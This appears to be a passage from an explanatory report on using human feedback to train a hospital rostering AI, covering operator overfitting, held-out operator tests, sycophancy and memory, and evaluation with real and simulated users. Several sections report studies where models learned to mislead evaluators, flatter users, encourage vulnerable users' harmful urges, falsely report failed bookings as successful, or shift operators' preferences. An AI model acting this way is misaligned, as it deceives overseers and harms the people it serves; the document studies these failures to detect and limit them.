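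Two notes may conflict, perhaps because the system added a new rule without removing the old one. If both are hard constraints, the solver can check whether any roster satisfies both. If they are softer preferences, an engineer can generate the roster several times with the notes in different orders. If the result consistently depends on which note comes first, the manager needs to decide between them.

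Performance on earlier tasks can fall while the overall average stays the same. Suppose the ward keeps 20 ordinary months and 20 holiday months as a fixed test, and the system passes 14 of each. After an update, it passes 18 ordinary months and 10 holiday months. The total is still 28 out of 40, so the ward has to score each kind of month separately to see the decline. The test should also include general instruction-following tasks. The ward should keep the previous version of the system so it can undo a harmful update. When the manager's preferences change, someone has to update the expected answers too, or the system will lose marks for following the new preferences.

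## Detecting and limiting overfitting to particular operators

A system that remembers everything one manager has said can fit that manager too closely. It can mistake the manager's habits for facts about the problem, for example by treating a convenient four-week pattern as a requirement. It can learn to please or persuade the manager, perhaps by attaching a reassuring explanation to a poor roster. It can also change what the manager wants, for instance by proposing split shifts every month until the manager stops objecting.

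Each failure needs its own check. Testing whether the learned scores predict other managers' choices can reveal habits particular to one manager. Persuasion may work on other managers too, so detecting it requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, such as the number of nights without an experienced nurse. Detecting a change in the manager's wishes requires comparing them with a record of the earlier ones.

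Fitting an operator closely is the aim when a choice affects only that operator, such as the layout of the roster or the tone of a summary. It is a mistake when the right answer doesn't depend on who is asked. For example, a manager who thinks a nurse is qualified to run a night shift may be wrong. Close fit is also a mistake when it harms people who had no say. A manager may be happy with a roster that makes the same two nurses work every weekend. The penalty for refusing a leave request is an intermediate case, because the manager has the authority to set it but it affects the nurses.

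### Why 600 labels can be worth 29

Suppose three managers give 200 judgements each. That looks like plenty of data, but each manager's answers share that manager's habits. Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative:

effective sample = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the total number of labels, *m* is the number from each person, and *ρ* is the correlation between two labels from the same person. If *ρ* is 0.1, the result is 600 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 29.

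| Operators | Labels from each | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 29 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 30 |
| 30 | 20 | 207 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same three managers would add almost no information, because the effective sample can't exceed 3 / 0.1 = 30. If 60% of the labels favour less overtime over fewer refusals, 600 independent labels would give a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. With an effective sample of 29, the interval is 42% to 78%, so the hospital can't tell which option most managers would prefer.

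The correction applies to conclusions about managers in general, but all 600 labels still help predict what these three managers will choose. Three people are too few to estimate *ρ* well, so 29 is a rough figure.

Large public datasets can have the same weakness. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that about 115 people labelled Anthropic's HH dataset, compared with 3,196 for Community Alignment. If the correlation between labels from the same person were 0.1, those 115 people could provide no more information than 1,150 independent labels, however many labels each person gave.

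Having one person judge the same items twice doesn't help detect or limit overfitting to that person. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a single reviewer judged 50 test items again after a delay, without seeing the first verdicts, and gave the same verdict 92% of the time. The paper notes that this measures the reviewer's consistency, not whether a second reviewer would agree. All four disagreements came from one family of similar questions, so the 50 items provided far less evidence than 50 independent ones would have.

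### The held-out operator test

A *held-out operator test* measures a model on people who gave none of its training feedback. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) distinguishes two ways of splitting the data. The usual *instance split* puts different texts in the training and test sets, but the same people may have labelled both. A held-out operator test uses an *annotator split*, which puts different people in each set, though the same text may appear in both. The strictest test holds out both the people and the rosters.

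Like the other personalisation experiments described earlier, *LoRe* (2025) first adapts the model to a few labels from each new person. A ward system should report its accuracy on new managers before and after this step, since a large improvement means the managers differ in ways the system can learn.

In a hypothetical example, six managers compare rosters from their own wards, and one shared reward model learns from their choices. An engineer sets aside 50 of each manager's comparisons for testing. They train the model once on all the remaining comparisons, then six more times, leaving out a different manager's comparisons each time.

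| Manager | Accuracy with this manager in training | Accuracy with this manager left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 76% |
| 3 | 80% | 74% |
| 4 | 84% | 78% |
| 5 | 80% | 48% |
| 6 | 82% | 76% |
| Average | 82% | 72% |

The model's accuracy is 82% in the ordinary test, but for a seventh manager it should be closer to 72%, and could be much lower. Most of the gap comes from manager 5. The model predicts 80% of that manager's choices once it has learned from similar ones, so they aren't erratic. The other gaps are each small enough to be chance, though they are all in the same direction.

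The table doesn't show whether the manager or the ward is unusual. If manager 5 runs the only ward with 12-hour shifts, the model can identify that ward's rosters and learn separate rules for them. The hospital could ask the other managers to judge those rosters. If they make the same choices as manager 5, the ward has different needs, and the reward model should have a feature for long shifts. If they don't, the choices probably reflect manager 5's own taste.

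Many open preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, don't release the annotator IDs this test needs, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by paid annotators. The language model BERT did better when it also received a code identifying each example's annotator. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. BERT could also recognise some of the most productive annotators from their text alone.

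The researchers then tested BERT on examples by authors who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split for all five groups of unseen authors. On the other two datasets, it fell for about half the groups. The unseen authors might have written harder questions, so the researchers moved up to 30% of one author's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that author's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on two of the datasets, which suggests that BERT had done worse before because it hadn't learned the author's habits. On the largest dataset, where the writing was divided more evenly among authors, accuracy hardly changed.

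Edits, comments and demonstrations probably carry a higher risk of overfitting to particular operators than comparisons do, because writing reveals more of a person's habits than choosing between options.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) found a related problem in models that read a person's history. With 323 users split into two halves, accuracy averaged 78.4% on users in the training half and 73.8% on the others. Another experiment trained models with each user's history replaced by that of one similar user. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost the same as the 79.4% with the real histories. When the models trained on borrowed histories received the real ones at test time, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The borrowed history may have worked partly as an identifier that the model had learned to associate with a particular user's habits.

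Results for reward models are more encouraging. *CoPL* (2025), which learns from users who make similar choices, was about as accurate for new users as for known ones once it had seen some of the new users' choices. But its data contained only a few preset types of user, so every new user resembled someone in the training set, which may not be true of real managers.

### Winning approval without doing better

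A system that misleads every operator can still pass the held-out operator test. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models mislead human evaluators. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

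| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple software tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became barely more correct, if at all. The programmers evaluating them put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests for them. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the evaluator wrote. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

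Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after training, so new evaluators would probably not have exposed the problem. The experiment used small models that are now old, and the evaluators would presumably have caught more errors with more time. Still, a ward manager who checks a month of shifts between other duties works under similar time pressure.

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The updated model also encouraged impulsive actions and validated users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

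OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

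The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it anyway. A trial that measures whether users like an answer can't show that the answer pleases them too much. OpenAI later committed to letting concerns like the testers' block a launch even when the test results are good.

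A small number of susceptible users may be enough to teach a model to target them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, and only 2% of them would reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

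The fixes helped only partly. Adding safety examples, even up to three quarters of the training data, was not particularly effective in the therapy setting. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations sometimes worked, but it could also make the behaviour subtler. In a booking task, an assistant trained without the filter told users that failed bookings had succeeded, while one trained with it stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking.

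These results don't show how often this happens in practice, because all the users were simulated and were unusually easy to exploit in some settings. But they do show why a personal assistant is a harder case than a system trained by paid raters. A model trained by paid raters usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, whereas a system with one manager's notes can learn what works on that manager.

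### Does memory make a system more agreeable?

Agreeing with a manager isn't always a fault, since the manager is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only *inappropriate agreement*, where an answer goes along with a claim that it should correct or qualify. In the human comparisons it examines first, people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was justified.

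The datasets differed most on incorrect moral or interpersonal claims, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whom developers ask, and how, may therefore matter more than any general human liking for flattery. Rubrics can also encourage inappropriate agreement. One AI-written rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and training with it produced more such agreement than training with the opposite rubric.

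Adding information about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests that the match with the user matters more than the extra text. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the question, the total increase was only 2.4 points. The users were synthetic, and the questions were designed to invite agreement.

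*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real chatbot histories from 38 students, who made an average of 90 queries each over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the poster was at fault.

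Memory profiles distilled from the conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. For the three affected models, the full conversations raised the rate by only 2 to 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile may have mattered more than the profile's contents. That could also help explain why they found larger increases than Bhattacharjee and colleagues did.

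*PersistBench* (2026) tested the reverse step, removing memories from the prompt. This substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, but about 30% of answers still failed. Overall, the evidence suggests that memory often makes sycophancy worse, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Memory isn't the only cause, so switching it off is only a partial remedy.

A ward can test its own system with the three kinds of sycophancy that *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes:

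- **Facts:** The manager states that a nurse has a qualification that the staff records don't show. The system should point out the conflict.
- **Memories:** The manager claims to have approved split shifts last month, and no such approval exists. The system shouldn't confirm it.
- **Values:** The manager describes a dispute with a nurse over leave. The system's view of who acted fairly shouldn't change when the nurse tells the same story.

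### When the system can change what people want

The methods so far treat the manager's preferences as something to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the system's actions can change those preferences.

In their example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first showing and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later showing +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 0. By that count, the best plan is to convert him, although the original Bob would never want it.

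Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences removes that incentive, but if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and never help him reconsider. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change. All of them either allow undesirable influence or are so cautious that, in many situations, doing nothing is the only acceptable action.

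Manipulation and learning also look the same mathematically. Suppose one manager tries split shifts for a month and finds that nurses with children prefer them. Another rejects the same proposal ten times and then gives up. Both records show a manager who used to refuse split shifts and now accepts them. Choices may also change when wishes haven't. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers.

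This is an argument about incentives, so it doesn't show that any particular system will act on them. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence from simulation, where a chatbot learned to play down the risks of a harmful action because users who took that action rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

The period over which a system counts rewards affects its incentive to influence operators. A system that maximises a year of approval might gain from making next month's manager easier to satisfy, while one that scores each roster separately does not. Carroll and colleagues consider a shorter period a useful safeguard, but an imperfect one because it can encourage other kinds of influence.

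### Remedies and their costs

To avoid learning one person's habits, the hospital should ask more people fewer questions each. Recruiting and training more people costs more, and they will disagree more. In *PrefMoE* (2026), several reward models got worse on simulated robot tasks as the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100 with the total number of labels fixed. The performance of a model that sent different kinds of preference to different sub-networks stayed about the same. Adding operators therefore helps most when the model can represent their differences.

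Averaging towards the group, as in the earlier shrinkage calculation, stops a few odd answers from having too much influence, but it also slows adaptation to a manager who really is unusual.

Modelling each rater separately preserves those differences but needs far more data. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used hundreds of annotations from each of four people and reports that newcomers with only a few examples remain a problem. Separate models may also make it easier for the system to learn to please each rater, and Williams and colleagues expect such models to make targeted manipulation worse. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a compromise in which the reward model predicts both an average score and a spread. If the spread for a roster is wide, the system can ask the manager instead of assuming that the average applies.

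Outsiders can check whether the AI's explanations are swaying the manager's judgment. A manager from another ward could judge a sample of rosters without seeing those explanations, and with more time than the usual review allows. Nurses could report whether the roster worked. An outsider may miss local reasons for an odd-looking shift, so a disagreement should lead to a discussion rather than automatically overrule the manager.

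Personal feedback shouldn't change facts or shared constraints. The 11-hour rule shouldn't weaken, however often the manager approves rosters with 10 hours between shifts. The same applies to staff qualifications and any safety rule the hospital has separated from personal taste. Someone then has to keep these records accurate, because the manager's feedback can't correct a wrong entry.

The fact-checker could also run without the manager's profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest excluding profiles from tasks that call for correction. But the checker would then sometimes object to exceptions that the manager had agreed for good reasons. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests the finer skill of knowing when to ignore, limit, update or use a memory.

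Dutta and colleagues propose that the AI must clearly report every change to the goal itself, and that a second agent should alert the expert when it doesn't. The main agent must not be able to manipulate this monitor. On the ward, a notice might read: "You accepted two rosters with split shifts, so their penalty has fallen from 2 points to 0.5. Keep this change?" It should also show the penalty from a year ago, since twelve small changes can add up to one that the manager would have refused. Too many notices would train the manager to click "yes", so minor changes could wait for a monthly summary.

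### Does averaging silence minorities?

Common practice partly supports this objection. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), developers usually combine several people's judgements, for example by majority vote, before fitting a reward model. A vote removes the minority's choices from the data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) adds that developers handle such decisions in very different ways and often don't explain why.

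A reward model's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on the pairs where users disagree. In one of CoPL's tests, a single reward model for all users had an overall accuracy of 61.8%. It was right on 74.5% of the pairs on which users' preferences agreed, but on only 49.9% of those on which they conflicted, which is about chance.

Removing unreliable annotators first doesn't solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that consistency varied gradually between annotators, with no separate group of unreliable ones. A filter can also misclassify consistent disagreement as carelessness, as the earlier reliability estimates could.

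Averaging is often unnecessary, because two wards can have different rosters. The objection matters most when one decision has to serve people whose interests conflict.

Suppose 20 nurses must share one roster. Roster P is worth 1 point to 18 of them and −6 to the other two, who would work every weekend. Roster Q is worth 0.2 points to everyone. P wins a vote by 18 to 2 and also has the higher average, 0.3 against 0.2. Q wins under a rule that protects the worst-off nurse. But such a rule lets one person block a roster that suits everyone else and rewards people for exaggerating their objections.

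Limiting the burden on any one nurse avoids most of this. If nobody may work more than two weekends a month, P is invalid however popular it is, and the system can still use average preferences to choose among the remaining rosters. The hospital has to set that limit with the nurses, because a system that learns only from managers has no feedback from the people the limit protects.

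## Checking with people that the feedback helps

People have to judge the results with and without the feedback to find out whether it helps. After a year of feedback, the ward's system may have an accurate reward model and many stored comments but still produce rosters that are no better. The reward model may accurately predict which draft the manager will choose when all the drafts are mediocre. The system may also retrieve an old comment correctly but apply it where it does harm.

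### When memory didn't improve the answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a test with 87 people, who made about 1,000 judgements on answers to their own questions. Each person used their ChatGPT history to produce a personal profile and a list of recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, a language model wrote one answer with nine of the person's memories in its prompt and one without any. The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories.

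| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers picked the pairs in which memory had changed the answer most, so the figures don't describe everyday queries. The results also varied by model, which the averages don't show. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answers with memory more often for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%.

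Automatic judges favored memory much more than people did. On the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and a Skywork reward model chose it 81% of the time. Neither judge predicted people's choices much better than always picking the answer without memory, which was right 55% of the time. A team that relied on these judges would have concluded that memory clearly improved the answers.

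The researchers then trained their own reward model on people's choices, using 12 criteria, and it predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people left out of training. When ten participants repeated their judgements three days later, they kept 74% of their strong preferences. By the earlier calculation for repeated judgements, a perfect model could reach roughly 85%, so theirs can probably be improved. The two criteria with the most weight were the number of headings and the length of the answer, which have little to do with memory. Without the memory criteria, accuracy was 67.0%. Nobody has yet used the model to train an assistant, so its accuracy doesn't show that it would lead to better answers.

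Zhang, Liu and August (2026) reached a similar result in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, using conversations from 50 real users. They gave five language models only the facts about a user that most annotators considered relevant to the request. Even so, the annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3.

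This low correlation may come from the ratings as much as from the models, because the three annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, and the users themselves might have given a clearer signal.

Several of the automatic judges also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but the annotators showed almost no such preference. On the ward, a note saying "Nights arranged as you asked in March" might raise an automatic judge's score without improving any shifts.

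### Four versions to compare

A test of the whole roster system needs four versions of the same work:

- The AI system without the manager's feedback.
- The AI system with the feedback.
- The AI system without feedback, but with the cost of the manager's time spent on more computing.
- The manager working alone with ordinary tools.

The first two should differ only in the feedback. In *HiLSVA* (2026), 12 participants used a system for scientific graphics in three modes, but the modes differed both in how much people took part and in whether the system learned from them. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two effects.

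The version without feedback also needs to be clear about what human input it starts with. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) notes that its autonomous AI agents began with a dataset, software and evaluation method that people had designed. If the ward's "no feedback" version already includes the rule about new nurses, the test won't measure the benefit of that rule.

The computing version matters because feedback costs money. If the manager spends 90 minutes on a roster and an hour of the manager's time costs $60, the hospital could spend the same $90 on computing. At 10 cents a draft, that buys 900 more drafts. If the solver has already found the highest-scoring roster, the extra drafts will add nothing, and a better language model might be a better use of the money.

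In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), hints from the researchers raised GPT-4o's average score on a set of hard workplace tasks from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated rounds of self-improvement raised it by only 0.04. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the hints gave it crucial insights that a real operator may not have. *ASI-Bench* (2026) reports that complete guidance on method sharply reduced computing costs in research tasks, whereas incomplete guidance could increase them. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), average results in coding and research rose as users became more involved, though the gains varied between tasks.

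### Do people and AI do better together?

The version with the manager alone shows whether the AI is useful at all, but it is an easy standard to beat. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

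The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (−0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, which could be chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Whether people or the AI performed better at the start mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

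One of the experiments used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

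Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older classifiers, so the same researchers published an update on generative AI in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The update covers only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the newest models.

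*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out when a human and an AI together can outperform either alone. Suppose the manager and the AI each judge whether staffing is safe on each of 100 nights. Both are right about 70 nights, only the AI is right about 15, only the manager is right about 10, and both are wrong about 5. The AI alone is therefore right about 85 nights and the manager alone about 80.

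The manager then sees the AI's answers and reconsiders the 25 disagreements, of which the AI was right in 15 and the manager in 10. If the manager now chooses correctly in 12 of those 15 and 8 of those 10, the total is 90 correct answers. Tossing a coin would give 82.5 on average, which is worse than the AI's 85 alone. When agreed answers stand, the combination beats the AI only if the manager overrules it correctly more often than wrongly. In the 90-answer case, the manager does so correctly 8 times and wrongly 3 times. Campagner and colleagues also found in clinical data that people can correct an AI less when it is much more accurate than they are, so a better AI system doesn't automatically make a better team.

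These results apply only indirectly to the roster system. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, whereas the ward's manager also shapes what the AI produces next. The staffing example also has right answers, unlike the trade-off between overtime and refused leave. The evidence supports leaving checks that have right answers to a program and trade-offs like this one to the manager. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this was an exploratory comparison across studies, and the difference may have other causes.

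### What simulated users can and can't settle

Much of the evidence in earlier sections came from language models simulating the operator. Simulation makes it practical to test dozens of designs over many sessions, and to repeat a test exactly after changing one part, but it can make a system look better than it is.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users usually gave all the details at once and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people. GPT-5.1 gave the conversations higher ratings than people did, especially on how human the agent seemed. More capable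 models weren't reliably more realistic.

Training an assistant with simulated users can fail completely. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one small assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model fitted to real users' messages. They then had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks.

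| Assistant trained with | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fitted user | Wins against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated user | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fitted user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The first assistant improved by 20 points with its own simulated user but showed no measurable improvement with people. Testing it with the other simulated user would have given a useful warning, but it still seemed to improve by 12 points there. Fitting a simulator to real messages doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the customer-service study, four small models specialised in imitating people were less realistic overall than most of the general models shown alongside them, perhaps because they struggled to follow the task instructions.

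Simulated and real users can also lead to different conclusions about which method works. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* tested two ways of learning from edits. With GPT-4o as the editor, both beat a system that learned nothing. With 30 people as editors, only the method that kept a running list of preferences improved significantly between the first summary and the last. That result is doubtful, because people in that group had begun cutting sentences instead of rewriting them, a sign of fatigue that the simulation didn't show.

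The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), where ratings from simulated users with detailed profiles correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings in mathematics tutoring and document writing. That correlation is high enough to use simulated users for choosing which versions to test with people. Simulated managers are also useful for finding software faults, such as a withdrawn rule that keeps coming back. A system that fails even with a cooperative simulated manager is unlikely to do well with a busy real one.

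A human study should come before any claim that feedback improves rosters, saves time or earns justified trust, or that managers like being remembered. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the systems' ranking holds.

### A test plan for the ward

The hospital can start with past months, because nobody will have to work the new rosters. Twelve managers each take six months from their own wards, using only months the system hasn't seen. Each manager writes the rosters alone for three of those months, chosen at random, and gives the AI feedback on the rosters for the other three. For all six months, the software also produces a version without feedback and one with extra computing.

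One manager from another ward and two nurses then choose between pairs of rosters for the same month, and the majority choice counts. None of them has given the system feedback, and they don't know which version is which. The hospital replaces staff names with codes and removes the AI's explanations. The manager who gave the feedback judges the same pairs separately, some weeks later.

| Measure | How to collect it |
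|---|---|
| Quality | The judges' choices, and whether they would use the roster at all |
| Constraint violations | A program's count of rest periods under 11 hours and of nights with a new nurse alone |
| Manager's time | Logged minutes, including feedback, corrections and final checks |
| Effect on people who gave no feedback | Refusals and weekends for each nurse, including the worst-off |

The ward should time the work instead of asking managers how long it took. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a case in which participants and experts all predicted that AI would greatly speed up the work, but it slowed the work down. Outside judges are necessary because, as *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns, people who help shape a system may trust it too much. The outside judges also provide a held-out operator test of the finished rosters. The automatic count needs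 some human checks because, in the customer-service study, people considered 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic test successful.

The main comparison is between the version with feedback and the one with extra computing, over the 36 months that have both. The hospital should fix the rule in advance:

- If the feedback version wins 24 or more, continue collecting feedback.
- If it wins 18 or fewer, stop.
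- If it wins 19 to 23, test more months before deciding.

If feedback makes no difference, the first rule would wrongly approve it about 3% of the time. The second rule would wrongly stop the feedback version about 1% of the time if its true win rate is 70%, and 15% of the time if it is 60%. The real error rates will be somewhat higher, because each manager supplies three of the months.

Other results could also justify stopping. If giving feedback takes the manager longer than writing a roster by hand, and the judges see no improvement over handwritten rosters, the time is wasted. The hospital can compare feedback-based and handwritten rosters fairly by measuring each against the no-feedback version for its own month. If the feedback version leaves new nurses alone on more nights, the hospital should pause collecting feedback until someone finds the cause. If only the manager who gave the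 feedback prefers the results, the hospital should stop using that feedback to train a reward model shared between wards, though it may still suit that manager's own settings.

A version that passes should go to a few wards for three months of real use, since data from past months can't show whether nurses will swap shifts or complain. After that, the hospital can freeze a copy of the system every six months and have the judges compare it with the current version. Once the current version wins no more than about half of these comparisons, the ward can keep what the system has learned and stop asking routine questions until a new manager arrives or the ward's work changes.
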